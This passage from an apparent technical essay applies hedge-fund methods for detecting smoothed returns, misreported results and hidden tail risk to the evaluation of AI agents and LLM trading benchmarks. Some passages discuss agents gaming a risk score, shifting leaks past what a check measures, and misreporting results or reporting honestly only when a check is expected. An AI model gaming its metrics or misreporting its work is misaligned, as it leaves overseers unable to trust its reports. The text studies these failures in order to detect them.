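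Once a developer trains an agent to lower a risk score or make it easy to forecast, the score may stop measuring the danger. Schwarzer and Niekum ran into this problem in their first training runs on the toxic prompts. The forecasts improved in all 12 runs, and at every model size the highest probability of an offensive first word fell by an average of at least 47 orders of magnitude. But the models that the researchers checked no longer gave a usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and most of their replies consisted of asterisks.

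Direct training on the same score also broke the models. Both methods penalized changes to the model's ordinary behavior, but they applied the penalty to the token that opens the model's private reasoning instead of the first token of the reply. The researchers do not count these runs as evidence for their method. In the later runs that changed the model as little as possible, they moved the penalty to the reply, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

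The researchers also checked whether training in the password game had only moved the leaks later in the reply. The risk score covers only the first token, so a model could earn a low score by revealing the password a few words later. They sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before and after training. Before training, the model revealed the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came after the first token. After either forecast training or direct training, it revealed the password in none.

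A budget agent trained to limit its dependence on any one supplier could split its money between two suppliers with the same owner. Its dependence score would fall by half, but the possible loss would stay the same, and the forecast of the score might still be accurate. A developer could guard against this by keeping a different stress test out of training, such as one in which several suppliers fail at once, and checking whether losses in that test also fall.

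## Fund data: smoothed and misreported returns

All the scores and forecasts so far rely on the recorded results being accurate. Hedge funds report their own returns, usually monthly, and their managers often have to price assets that nobody has traded recently. A fund's reporting can therefore make it look steady even if the value of its assets swings widely.

### How smoothing works

Suppose a fund owns an office building. The building has no monthly market price, so the manager starts from the last valuation and adjusts it as evidence comes in. If property prices suddenly fall by 10%, the reported value may take months to reflect the whole fall. A manager who wants the fund to look safe can create the same delay on purpose.

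Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004) covered both cases with one model, which Bollen and Krepely (2006), in *A screen for fraudulent return smoothing in the hedge fund industry*, explain and extend. The return that investors see in month t is a weighted sum of the true returns R in that month and the k months before it:

reported return = θ₀R_t + θ₁R_{t−1} + … + θ_kR_{t−k}

The weights θ_j lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the fund eventually reports every gain and loss in full and its average return stays the same. If the true returns are independent, the reported variance is the true variance multiplied by Σθ_j², and the correlation between each reported return and the one m months earlier (the autocorrelation at lag m) is Σθ_jθ_{j+m} / Σθ_j².

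With smoothing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a 10% loss appears as losses of 5%, 3% and 2% in successive months. The variance falls to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 of its true value, which raises the Sharpe ratio by a factor of 1/√0.38, or 1.62. The autocorrelation is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2)/0.38 = 0.55 at a lag of one month and 0.26 at two months. Smoothing also distorts forecasts that extrapolate from the largest losses, because an isolated loss looks half as large as it was.

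An investor can use the autocorrelations to undo the distortion. Under the model, the true variance is the reported variance times 1 + 2 × (the sum of the autocorrelations). Here the multiplier is 1 + 2 × (0.55 + 0.26), or about 2.6, which cancels the factor of 0.38.

Smoothing also hides a fund's dependence on the market. The fund above seems to have only half its true exposure if an investor compares its returns with the market's in the same month. The other half appears as a response to the market's returns in the previous two months. Bollen and Krepely cite a 2001 study by Asness and colleagues in which hedge fund indices' apparent advantage over the market disappeared once the researchers accounted for the previous months' market returns.

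Getmansky and colleagues found an average first autocorrelation of 0.12 among hedge funds. Bollen and Krepely found similar values in another database, with data up to the end of 2003. The last column below applies the variance correction to their averages, assuming that funds spread each return over only two months:

| Type of fund | Average first autocorrelation | Implied overstatement of the Sharpe ratio |
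|---|---|---|
| Global macro | 0.05 | 5% |
| Long-only shares | 0.06 | 6% |
| Emerging markets | 0.19 | 17% |
| Distressed companies | 0.20 | 18% |
| Funds of hedge funds | 0.22 | 20% |

For a single fund, these values are hard to distinguish from chance. With T independent returns, the estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about 1/√T. For 60 monthly returns that is 0.13, so an estimate has to exceed about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level.

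The highest values in the table belong to funds whose assets rarely trade and funds that invest in other hedge funds. Funds that trade futures, which have a market price every day, showed very little autocorrelation. Honest managers with hard-to-price assets would produce this pattern, but dishonest managers could too, and the model alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Losses reported more slowly than gains

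To separate the two explanations, Bollen and Krepely looked for a pattern of delaying losses but not gains. Only a dishonest manager should want this pattern, since delaying a loss keeps nervous investors from leaving, while delaying a gain makes the fund look worse than its competitors.

Their model for this behavior was the currency options desk at National Australia Bank, which announced losses of 360 million Australian dollars in January 2004. The traders had entered false transactions to meet profit targets that determined their pay. They overstated their results in nine of 15 months, including five when they reported a profit but had made a loss. They understated profits in four months, each time to work off an earlier overstatement. Fraud cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also suggest that funds overstate returns more often than they understate them.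 At least 34 of 53 hedge fund cases involved misrepresented returns, and the SEC's releases on them never mention undervalued assets.

The test is a regression of each month's return on the previous month's, with an extra term for months that follow a bad one:

return_t = a + b × return_{t−1} + d × return_{t−1} × (1 after a bad month, otherwise 0)

The test flags a fund if d is significantly above zero, which means losses carry over into the next month more than gains do. Investors can't see the true return, so the researchers classified each month as good or bad using the part of the fund's return that market movements explain.

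In simulations, the test flagged about 2% of funds that smoothed both gains and losses. Among funds that smoothed only losses, it flagged about 80% with ten years of data, 50% with five years and 33% with three. It flagged about a third of these funds when the simulations matched the funds' actual histories and the researchers had to infer the market factors.

On real data, the test flagged 178 of 3,689 funds, or 4.8%. Chance alone should produce about 2.5%, or 92 funds. The test flagged only 0.9% of 5,458 mutual funds, whose managers have little say over valuations, and that rate would correspond to 34 of the 3,689 funds. So between a fifth and a half of the flags may be accidental. The test also flagged five of the 18 funds in the database that the SEC had pursued for fraud. That is a much higher rate than among funds in general, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be from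 about 10% to 53%.

This test could flag honest funds if their assets become harder to price when markets fall. The low rate of flags among mutual funds is only weak evidence against this explanation, because most of the shares they hold trade constantly. The flags in almost every hedge fund category, including those with liquid assets, are stronger evidence. Flags were also more common where managers had reason to fear withdrawals. A one-standard-deviation increase in the volatility of investors' cash flows raised a fund's chance of a flag from 5.0% to 6.4%. The journal version, *Conditional Return Smoothing in the Hedge Fund Industry* (2009), reports the same link with cash flows.

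### The missing small losses

Managers who report small losses as small gains leave a gap in the distribution of returns just below zero. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, pooled monthly returns across funds and found far more small gains than small losses. According to Vanderbilt University's *hedge fund study reveals distorted reporting* (2008), the sample had more than 215,000 returns from over 4,200 funds between 1994 and 2005, and nearly 10% looked distorted.

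The method fits a smooth curve to the distribution of returns and checks whether the counts just below and just above zero differ from the curve by more than chance would explain. Jylhä (2011), in *Hedge Fund Return Misreporting*, notes that the method needs tens of thousands of returns, so it can reveal misreporting in a large group of funds but not in a single fund.

Two further results pointed to manipulation. The jump at zero, or kink, was absent in the three months before an audit. It also disappeared when the researchers combined returns over two months, as it should if managers inflated one month's return and reversed the overstatement in the next.

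Fees can create a kink at zero in the distribution of reported returns even when nobody misreports. Suppose a fund charges 20% of each month's gain and nothing on a loss. True returns between 0 and 0.5% then shrink to between 0 and 0.4%, while losses are unchanged. Reported returns are therefore 25% more crowded just above zero than just below it. Jorion and Schwarz (2014), in *Are hedge fund managers systematically misreporting?*, found that fees account for almost the whole kink among funds that buy some shares and bet against others. They add that illiquid assets and interest rates that can't fall below zero can also produce a kink.

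*Discontinuities in Returns* (Chan, 2021) is the most direct challenge to the idea that managers cause the kink by inflating valuations. It uses confidential filings from Australian pension funds, which split each return into income, such as dividends and rent, and capital gains or losses. Inflated valuations should produce a kink in the capital returns. Across 12,412 quarterly returns from 2013 to 2018, the kink appeared in total returns but not in capital returns. Removing the managers' own valuations of unlisted companies made no visible difference.

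Income was higher in quarters when a fund's assets had lost value, which created the kink by lifting many funds' returns from just below zero to just above it. The returns were before fees, so fees can't have caused this kink. Bollen and Pool had found no kink in the returns of American listed shares, but Chan did, even though those returns come from market prices that no fund manager controls.

Chan's explanation also weakens the evidence from two-month returns. Capital gains and losses grow relative to income over longer periods, so a kink caused by income fades too. The explanation accounts less easily for the hedge funds' kink disappearing before audits, since funds still receive dividends then. Chan points out that the pension funds have a kink despite compulsory annual audits. This shows that a kink can exist without manipulation, but it doesn't explain why the hedge funds' kink disappears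 before audits.

Cici, Kempf and Puetz (2010), in *The Valuation of Hedge Funds' Equity Positions*, checked valuations directly by comparing the values that hedge fund advisers reported for shares with closing prices. About 7% of positions didn't match, and the differences were economically significant for about a quarter of advisers. Advisers with larger mismatches also had a stronger kink and smoother returns. So the kink is some evidence of misreporting, even if innocent causes produce much of it.

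*Do hedge funds manage their reported returns?* found that funds under-reported returns earlier in the year and added the difference in December, when many managers' annual fees depend on the result. A test for delayed losses would miss these delayed gains.

### How well the flags predict fraud charges

In *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, Bollen and Pool (2012) combined these tests with several others. Some check for signs of invented numbers, such as too many returns of exactly zero, too many repeated values, or an unnatural mix of final digits. Another flags a fund whose returns don't move with any known investment style.

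One flag marks funds that report too few losing months. If a fund's monthly returns are normally distributed with a mean of 0.8% and a standard deviation of 2%, it should lose money in about 41 months out of 120. It would be flagged if it reported 34 or fewer losing months, because a count that low has less than a 10% chance of occurring.

*Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (Luce, 2010) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 8,770 funds from 1994 to 2008. Of these, 195 had faced SEC action or investor lawsuits. Of the funds accused of reporting violations, 51% had returns unrelated to any style, compared with 23% of funds with no charges. In a digest of the published article, Bilney (2013) reports that almost half the funds with reporting violations had a combined risk score above the 90th percentile for funds without problems.

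This is useful for deciding whom to inspect, but most alarms would be false. A tenth of the funds without charges, about 860, would be flagged. Even if all 195 problem funds had committed reporting violations, fewer than 100 of them would be flagged, so at most about one flagged fund in ten would be a known offender. Some of the other 860 may be undetected frauds, as Bollen suggests in Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010).

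Combining the flags into one score matters because honest funds easily trigger single flags. If eight independent flags each had a 10% false-alarm rate, 57% of honest funds would trigger at least one. Rounding alone can trigger a flag for repeated returns. A steady bond fund that earns between 0 and 1% a month and rounds to the nearest tenth of a percentage point has only 11 possible monthly returns, so some are bound to repeat.

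Investigating a false alarm takes substantial resources. Chan notes that Bollen and Pool's 2009 study implied over 20,000 manipulated returns in a database covering less than 40% of hedge funds. The SEC could examine only 321 hedge fund managers in 2006.

Bernard Madoff invented his fund's returns instead of smoothing real ones. He ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones, and Vanderbilt University put the fraud at $65 billion. The reported returns had little relation to known investment strategies, which is one of Bollen and Pool's flags. Invented records also tend to contain very few losses, because someone running such a scheme has no reason to report many. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, used similar statistical checks to warn the authorities as early as 2000, eight years before the fraud collapsed.

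An autocorrelation test is less reliable for detecting made-up returns than smoothed ones. Smoothing creates autocorrelation because each true return affects several reports, but someone who makes up returns can make up each one independently. In Madoff's case, the signs were visible for years, but nobody followed them up properly. Checking with an independent custodian whether the assets existed would have been more conclusive than any further statistical analysis.

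### Smoothed reports about AI agents

None of these studies covered AI agents, so applying their tests to agents relies on analogy. But the arithmetic of smoothing applies exactly to any report that averages past results.

A dashboard that shows the average of the last seven episodes is a smoothed record with seven equal weights. The smoothing is less obvious when a developer reports an agent's value estimate, its prediction of the total reward still to come, instead of actual results, much as a fund manager reports a valuation of a building. If each update moves the estimate only 10% of the way toward the latest evidence, changes in the estimate are weighted sums of the true changes, with weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on.

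| What the evaluator sees | Share of true variance | Sharpe ratio multiplied by | First autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 38% | 1.62 | 0.55 |
| Seven-episode moving average | 14% | 2.65 | 0.86 |
| Estimate that adjusts by 10% | 5% | 4.36 | 0.90 |

Either kind of agent report would raise Policy A's Sharpe ratio from 0.1 per episode to between 0.26 and 0.44 with no change in the policy.

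The autocorrelation test should work better on agents than on funds. With 250 episodes, its standard error is about 0.06, so it can detect even mild smoothing. If the evaluator starts each episode afresh and presents tasks in random order, the true results are independent by design, and autocorrelation can't be attributed to hard-to-price assets, as it can in funds. The test is harder to interpret for agents in everyday use, where difficult tasks may arrive in clusters or the agent may carry memories from one task to the next.

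The test can miss delayed costs entirely. Suppose a coding agent saves time by skipping checks, and the resulting bugs take a month to appear. If the whole repair cost appears in the record a month late instead of being spread out, it may leave no autocorrelation. If another team pays for the repairs, the cost never enters the agent's record. To look for delayed costs, the evaluator can score the same tasks again after a month and check whether the scores fall. Finding costs that another team paid requires looking outside the agent's record.

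An agent that writes its own reports is closer to the traders at National Australia Bank. A shortage of results just below a pass mark would be equivalent to the missing small losses in fund returns. An evaluator can collect enough episodes to test for this, but the shortage may again have an innocent explanation, because a coding agent may keep working until it passes and then stop. Reports that show the same success rate on easy and hard tasks would be similar to fund returns unrelated to any style.

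Where logs exist, an evaluator can compare the agent's reports with an independent record, as Cici and colleagues did for funds. If 300 randomly chosen reports all prove accurate, the evaluator can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of reports are false. The agent must not be able to tell which reports the evaluator will check, or it could report honestly only when it expected a check. The kink in hedge funds' reported returns similarly disappeared before audits.

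These tests look for inaccurate reports, but Policy B's reports are accurate. Its results are independent, so its autocorrelation is close to zero before and after a crash. Some of the cruder tests would flag its clean record because it has only two distinct values and no losses, but Policy A's record also has only two distinct values. In the noisier version of Policy B, which the doubt ratio already misses, about 39% of ordinary returns would be losses, as in any honest record with the same average and spread. The tests for smoothing or invented numbers should not flag that version more often than chance.

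## Fund data: skewness and option-like exposure

A fund can report every return accurately and still carry a large hidden risk, because the risk lies in what it trades. Investors who suspect this look for large losses that outweigh the large gains, returns that depend on the market mainly when it falls, and returns that resemble those from selling options. All three signs are hard to see before a crash, even in a fund that only sells puts.

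### Eight years of selling puts

Lo invented such a fund and named it Capital Decimation Partners. It starts with $10 million and trades from January 1992 to December 1999. On each monthly expiry date it sells put options on the S&P 500 with at most three months to run. Their set level is about 7% below the current index, and the exchange's margin rules determine how many the fund can sell. Lo worked out the results from actual market prices:

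| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The period includes the crisis that followed Russia's default in 1998. The fund lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September, then gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87%. An investor might conclude that the fund had already survived the kind of crash its strategy was exposed to.

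In its first trade, in December 1991, the fund sold 2,300 put option contracts with a strike price of 360 for about $1.06 million, when the index was at 387. If the index had then fallen by 20.5%, as it did on one day in October 1987, the fund would have owed at least $12.0 million, more than its total capital.

### The same exposure without options

An investor who could see the fund's positions would notice the sold puts at once. Lo therefore describes a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which trades only ordinary shares, using borrowed money. These are some of its weekly positions in one of its 500 stocks:

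| Week | Share price | Shares held | Amount borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 | 7,057 | $296,974 |
| 3 | $36.50 | 33,013 | $1,240,629 |
| 7 | $39.88 | 5,843 | $185,111 |
| 25 | $40.13 | 2,140 | $33,445 |

The fund's trades replicate the sale of a two-year put option on 10 million shares with a strike price of $25. The fund buys after the price falls and sells after it rises, which resembles bargain hunting, but at each price it holds just enough shares to gain or lose what a seller of that put would. If the price fell well below $25 near the end of the two years, the fund would have to hold nearly all 10 million shares, about 1,400 times its opening position, and borrow to buy them while the price was falling.

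The danger depends on what the fund would hold at prices that have not occurred, which even a full list of its positions does not show. Lo adds that 500 puts on single stocks are worth more than puts on the index, so the second fund would probably have a better record than the first.

### What skewness can detect

Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. For normally distributed returns, a skewness estimate from n returns has a standard error of about √(6/n). With 250 episodes, that is about 0.15, so an estimate below −0.3 would be hard to explain by chance.

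Policy B's true skewness is about −22, but on a record with no crashes the estimate is close to zero, like Policy A's. A single crash in 250 episodes moves the estimate to about −15.7. Estimated skewness therefore makes the asymmetry obvious only after the evaluator has seen a crash.

Measuring the skewness takes longer. The skewness of a sample of n returns can't exceed (n − 2)/√(n − 1) in magnitude. For 250 episodes that limit is 15.7, which is below the magnitude of the true value, so no record of that length can show it. After one crash, the estimate is almost the same whether Policy B lost 20% or 90%. With k crashes the estimate is roughly −√(n/k), and reducing its standard error to 20% of the true value takes about six crashes, or 3,000 episodes.

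A put seller's record can be more misleading still. The monthly returns that Lo lists for Capital Decimation Partners give these estimates:

| Record from January 1992 to | Skewness |
|---|---|
| July 1998 | 1.6 |
| September 1998 | −1.7 |
| November 1998 | 0.5 |
| December 1999 | 0.3 |

Before the crisis, the skewness was strongly positive because the fund had a few very good months and almost no losses. It was briefly negative after the crash, then turned positive again. Put prices rise sharply in a crisis, so a seller who survives can collect larger fees afterward and recover earlier losses as prices return to normal. An investor who screened funds for negative skewness at the end of 1999 would have accepted this one.

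### Sensitivity in rising and falling markets

A put seller gains little from a rising market and loses heavily in a falling one. Lo looks for this pattern by estimating two sensitivities instead of one:

fund return = α + β⁺ × (market return in rising months) + β⁻ × (market return in falling months) + noise

Lo fitted this equation to monthly returns on hedge fund indices from January 1996 to November 1999. Five of the results are:

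| Type of fund | Rising markets (β⁺) | Falling markets (β⁻) |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging-market shares | 0.16 | 1.49 |
| Distressed companies | −0.11 | 0.58 |
| Merger arbitrage | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Option arbitrage | −0.78 | 0.33 |
| Global macro | 0.30 | 0.05 |

On these estimates, a 10% rise in the S&P 500 added 1.6% to the return on emerging-market share funds, and a 10% fall subtracted 14.9%. An investor who looked only at rising markets would have thought these funds nearly independent of American shares. The estimated sensitivity to falling markets, 1.49, has a standard error of about 0.5, so its size is uncertain.

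The sample also includes August 1998, so the crisis itself supplied part of the evidence. To see whether the method would have given any warning, we can apply it to Capital Decimation Partners before and after the crisis:

| Period | Rising markets (β⁺) | Falling markets (β⁻) | Standard error of β⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1992 to July 1998 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| January 1992 to December 1999 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

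Unlike skewness, the method clearly exposes the put seller when applied to the full record. But on the first 79 months it gives no warning, and if anything the fund looks safer in falling markets. Fitted to those months alone, the equation would have forecast a gain of about 0.4% for August 1998. Even with β⁻ two standard errors higher, the forecast would have been a loss of about 6%, compared with the actual loss of 18.3%.

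### Comparing funds with traded options

The two-slope equation assumes that a fund's sensitivity to the market changes when the market return crosses zero, but a put's strike price usually corresponds to a negative return. Agarwal and Naik (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, therefore compared fund returns with the returns on actual option strategies. One strategy is to buy S&P 500 puts with a strike price below the current index and two months to expiry, then sell them a month later. A fund that tends to lose money when this strategy gains is behaving like a put seller.

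Agarwal and Naik found this behavior in many share-focused strategies. They also found that the usual method of choosing a portfolio, which considers only the mean and variance of returns, underestimates the resulting tail risk. *Gamma Trading Skills in Hedge Funds* (2018) applied a related method to 10,958 funds, using traded options to replicate each fund's pattern of gains and losses. For 30% of the replicated funds, no evidence of skill in choosing investments remained after this adjustment.

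The comparison may give some warning before a crash. Put prices rise when investors become more nervous, so a fund that sells puts and values them honestly will record small losses at those times. The comparison would give less warning about Capital Decimation Partners II, because that fund holds no options.

### Measuring tail risk from returns and holdings

In *Tail risk in hedge funds*, Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2017) developed a score that doesn't require option prices. For each 24-month period, they identify the fund's two worst months and the market's two worst months. The fund gets 0.5 for each month that appears in both pairs. They multiply this total by the ratio of the fund's average loss in its two worst months to the market's average loss in its two worst months.

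A single score is weak evidence, because a fund whose returns were unrelated to the market would still have about a 16% chance of scoring above zero. The researchers therefore compared large groups drawn from 6,281 equity-focused funds between 1996 and 2012.

The funds with the highest scores earned 1.17% a month above the risk-free rate, compared with 0.49% for funds that scored zero. After a standard adjustment for other risks, the gap was still 4.7% a year, which an investor could easily mistake for skill. In October 2008, when the market fell by 17.2%, the high-scoring funds did worse than the zero-scoring funds by 16.8 percentage points. The scores used data only through September, so they predicted which funds would do worse. But the market had also fallen 9.2% in September, so the data behind the scores already included a fairly severe test of the funds.

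The researchers also checked whether lists of holdings would reveal the same risk. Large American investors have to disclose the shares they hold every quarter, and the researchers matched these filings with the returns of 793 hedge fund firms. On its own, the tail risk of the disclosed shares explained only about 5% of the variation in the firms' tail risk. The filings leave out short positions, including sold puts, and don't show what a firm trades between quarters.

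In a similar analysis of individual funds, sensitivity to Agarwal and Naik's put strategy explained 41% of the variation in tail-risk scores. This comparison makes the returns-based method look better than it is, because the sensitivities and the scores come from the same 24 months of returns.

Crash exposure seems to persist. *Tail risk and hedge fund returns* (2012) found that many of the worst-performing funds in the 1998 crisis were again among the worst in 2008. Firms can reduce the exposure, though. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that if the firms had kept the shares they held in March 2008, those shares would have had an average tail-risk score of 1.19 that October, compared with 1.11 for the shares they actually held.

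### Funds that crash together

An investor may hold many funds in the hope that they won't all fail at once. Investors usually check this by measuring the correlation between the funds' returns, but Lo shows that this correlation can reveal little about whether the funds will crash together.

Suppose two funds are unrelated in normal times. With probability p, a crash occurs and adds the same random shock to both. If the shock has variance σ_z² and each fund's ordinary variance is σ², their overall correlation is

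p / (p + σ²/σ_z²)

Lo sets p at 0.001 and makes the shock's variance ten times the ordinary variance. The overall correlation is then 0.001/0.101, or 0.0099, but during a crash it is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. Distinguishing 0.0099 from zero would take about 39,000 periods, or more than 3,000 years of monthly returns. The shock would need about 100 times the ordinary variance to raise the overall correlation to 0.1.

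Funds may share a weakness that is unrelated to what they trade. Agarwal and colleagues studied 39 funds that used the investment bank Lehman Brothers as their prime broker, which lends to a fund and handles its trades. In the year before Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008, these funds had an average tail-risk score of 0.39, compared with 0.45 for similar funds with other brokers. In the year after, the average rose to 0.82 for the Lehman funds and 0.57 for the others.

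A developer who runs several copies of Policy B that all depend on one supplier would have the same problem. If the copies always crash together, their true returns have a correlation close to 1, because the crash accounts for nearly all of the variance. But if their ordinary gains are independent, the correlation would be about zero in a record without a crash.

### Two failures and what was visible beforehand

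*How to Lose Money in Derivatives* (Lleo and Ziemba, 2014) reports that Victor Niederhoffer, an American futures trader, made 35% a year after fees for 15 years. In 1997 a bet on Thai shares reduced his fund from $120 million to $70 million. The fund had also sold many puts on S&P 500 futures, mostly for $4 to $6 each, which would pay out only if the futures fell below 830.

On October 27 and 28 the futures fell by about 10%, to 876. At that level the puts would have paid nothing at expiry, but their price had jumped to about $16. The fund's broker closed the position, leaving the fund about $20 million in debt. The market recovered within days, and the puts expired worthless. A stress test that measured only the payout at expiry would have missed this failure, because the fund ran out of money to support the position before the puts expired.

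The long record gave little warning, but there were other signs. A business partner had left in 1983, partly because of Niederhoffer's risk-taking, and the fund had lost $50 million on Thai shares before the crash.

A later Niederhoffer fund, Matador, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.81 by April 2006 and, by Lleo and Ziemba's count, only five losing months in 51. Between May and July 2006, the index fell by about 7% and Matador lost 67%. Lleo and Ziemba report a loss of 30.22% for both July 2002 and May 2006, so one of the two figures may be an error. If the 2002 figure is right, investors had a clear warning of what a falling market could do to the fund, yet Matador topped an industry ranking in both 2004 and 2005.

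Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) bought bonds it considered cheap, sold similar ones it considered expensive, and waited for the prices to converge. After fees, it returned 42.8% in 1995, 40.8% in 1996 and 17.1% in 1997. It then gave $2.7 billion back to investors, although it needed the money to absorb losses. By 1998 it had about $4 billion of its own capital and $129 billion of assets, so a fall of about 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out that capital.

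After Russia's default, investors sold risky bonds worldwide. LTCM's many trades had seemed diversified, but they lost money at the same time, and the fund lost $4.6 billion. As with Niederhoffer's puts, the positions later recovered, and the banks that rescued the fund made a profit.

The danger at LTCM was visible in its borrowing rather than its returns. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, identified excessive leverage as the main policy issue. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Long-Term Capital Management*, weak credit-risk management at banks and brokers had allowed the fund to grow too large and too leveraged. Examiners discovered those weaknesses only after the fund had nearly collapsed.

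We can't judge from these cases how reliable any warning sign is, because people rarely write up the funds that took similar risks and survived. Ziemba reports trading in the same options market as Niederhoffer, with one unhedged strategy that made money 76 times out of 77 between 1985 and 2006, not counting six quarters that a danger signal had ruled out. That record would look as suspicious as Niederhoffer's. To estimate the false-alarm rate, an investor would need data on all leveraged funds, including those that never failed.

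### Testing agents under stress

None of these studies covers trained agents, but an evaluator could apply the same methods to them with far more data on bad conditions than an investor has. In the 79 months of Capital Decimation Partners' record before August 1998, the S&P 500 fell by more than 2% in only five. An evaluator with a simulator could run 50 episodes at each of five stress levels.

The stress could be a fall in prices, a delay in deliveries or a rise in the error rate of a tool the agent uses. The evaluator assigns the levels at random, so that differences in results can't come from differences in the tasks, and then regresses the results on the level of stress. Comparing the average result at each level also helps, since a single slope can hide a sudden drop.

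The agent's behavior may change before its results do. When the share price in Lo's second example fell by 9%, the fund increased its holding almost fivefold. An evaluator can look for similar changes between calm and mildly stressful episodes, such as larger stakes, more borrowing or fewer checks. Such a change doesn't prove the agent is dangerous, since an investor who had found a real bargain would also buy more.

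Reading every action would not settle the question either, because the log covers only situations the agent has met. But an evaluator who can run the policy can test it in other situations. For Lo's fund, the equivalent would be finding out how many shares the fund would hold at $25, which an investor could not easily do. The test is reliable only if the evaluator also reproduces whatever else affects the agent's choice, such as its memory of earlier losses.

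Losses under mild stress are a good predictor of losses under severe stress if they grow in proportion to the stress, as they do for someone who owns shares. They are a poor predictor if the damage starts only beyond a threshold. Capital Decimation Partners lost 0.1% in April 1994, when the index fell by 5.3%, and 18.3% in August 1998, when the index fell by 8.9%. Similarly, Policy B might be unaffected by late deliveries but lose 90% of its budget when the supplier goes bankrupt.

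It can also fail when the agent depends on a reserve that mild stress doesn't exhaust, such as spare cash or the time of the people who correct its mistakes. With enough cash, Niederhoffer's fund could have waited for its puts to expire. Testing one agent at a time has a related weakness, because in a real crisis many agents may need the same lender, supplier or human reviewer at once.

An evaluator should keep raising the stress until the agent fails or the simulator is no longer realistic, and should test several stresses together. If the agent never fails, the evaluator should report the highest level tested. Any forecast beyond that level assumes that the pattern seen in the tests continues, which is not true for a put seller.

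## Records of AI agents in use

Hedge fund investors can study decades of monthly returns. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is a group of trading benchmarks, in which language models manage simulated money and researchers publish the results. A policy that hides tail risk would probably rank near the top of such a benchmark if the rules allowed it to take that risk.

### Six trading benchmarks

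Three of the benchmarks date from 2025. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models live prices and news each day and asked them how to divide a portfolio. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, a live contest between four agent designs, each tried with several models. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed four months of market history too recent to be in the models' training data.

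The 2026 benchmarks cover longer periods or riskier assets. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced KTD-Fin, which replays more than two years of Chinese share prices with names and dates disguised. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents trade options. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tested agents in a rally, a slow decline and a crash.

Besides the Sharpe ratio, most of them report the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak. Some report the win rate, the share of periods with a gain. StockBench uses the Sortino ratio, which divides the return by a measure that counts only losses.

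| Benchmark | Length of record | What agents could trade | Main scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days | 15 US shares, and separately ten prediction markets | Return, Sharpe, drawdown, win rate | The best model in shares gained 6% there and lost 34% in prediction markets |
| StockBench | 82 trading days | 20 US shares | Return, drawdown, Sortino | 11 of 13 models ranked above buying and holding |
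| Agent Market Arena | Two months | Two US shares and two cryptocurrencies, with bets on falling prices | Return, Sharpe, drawdown | The best Sharpe ratio for Tesla shares was 6.47, against 6.00 for holding them |
| KTD-Fin | 548 trading days | 300 Chinese shares | Ten measures, including Sharpe and drawdown | Exposure to the market and to investment styles explained most returns |
| LiveOption | The year 2025 | Options, within margin rules | Return, win rate, Sharpe, drawdown | All eight models typically lost money in both short-term tasks |
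| *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* | Three periods of 217 to 253 trading days | 56 US shares | Return, Sharpe, drawdown, alpha | No run out of 91 had a significant alpha |

If Policy B ran one episode per trading day, it would have a 90% chance of getting through LiveTradeBench's 50 days without a crash. Even over KTD-Fin's 548 days, the chance would be 33%.

These rankings also depend heavily on the market and the setup. Tesla's shares rose 47% during Agent Market Arena, so an agent that simply held them looked highly skilled. In the design with the best Tesla result, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.0 Flash cut the Sharpe ratio from 6.47 to 1.60, so the model mattered there, although Qian and colleagues conclude that an agent's design matters more than the model inside it. In StockBench, one model lost 4.6% when choosing among five shares and gained 3.2% when choosing among ten.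 That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the main test.

### Whether a hidden-tail policy could rank first

None of the usual scores would count against Policy B on a clean record. Over StockBench's 82 days, it would typically gain about 8.5%, compared with 2.5% for the most profitable model. With no losses, it would have no drawdown and an infinite Sortino ratio.

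Most of these benchmarks rule out such a policy by limiting which assets agents can trade. An agent that can only buy shares with its own cash cannot collect a steady fee for bearing a rare loss. It can at most imitate Lo's second fund by buying more shares as their price falls, but without borrowing it can lose no more than the shares themselves do. In LiveTradeBench's share test, all 21 models had a yearly volatility between 9% and 13%, far above the unnaturally low volatility of Policy B's clean record.

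LiveTradeBench's other test gives agents more room to hide tail risk. It uses Polymarket, a site where people bet on events by trading contracts that pay $1 if they are right. One contract was on whether Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. An agent that put its whole budget into "no" would have lost everything if Tether had become insolvent. If the price of "no" had instead risen from 97 to 99 cents during the test, the agent would have gained 2.1%, the third-best return in a field where 17 of the 21 models lost money. It would also have beaten the leader's Sharpe ratio of 2.38 if the price had moved by less than about 0.28% on a typical day.

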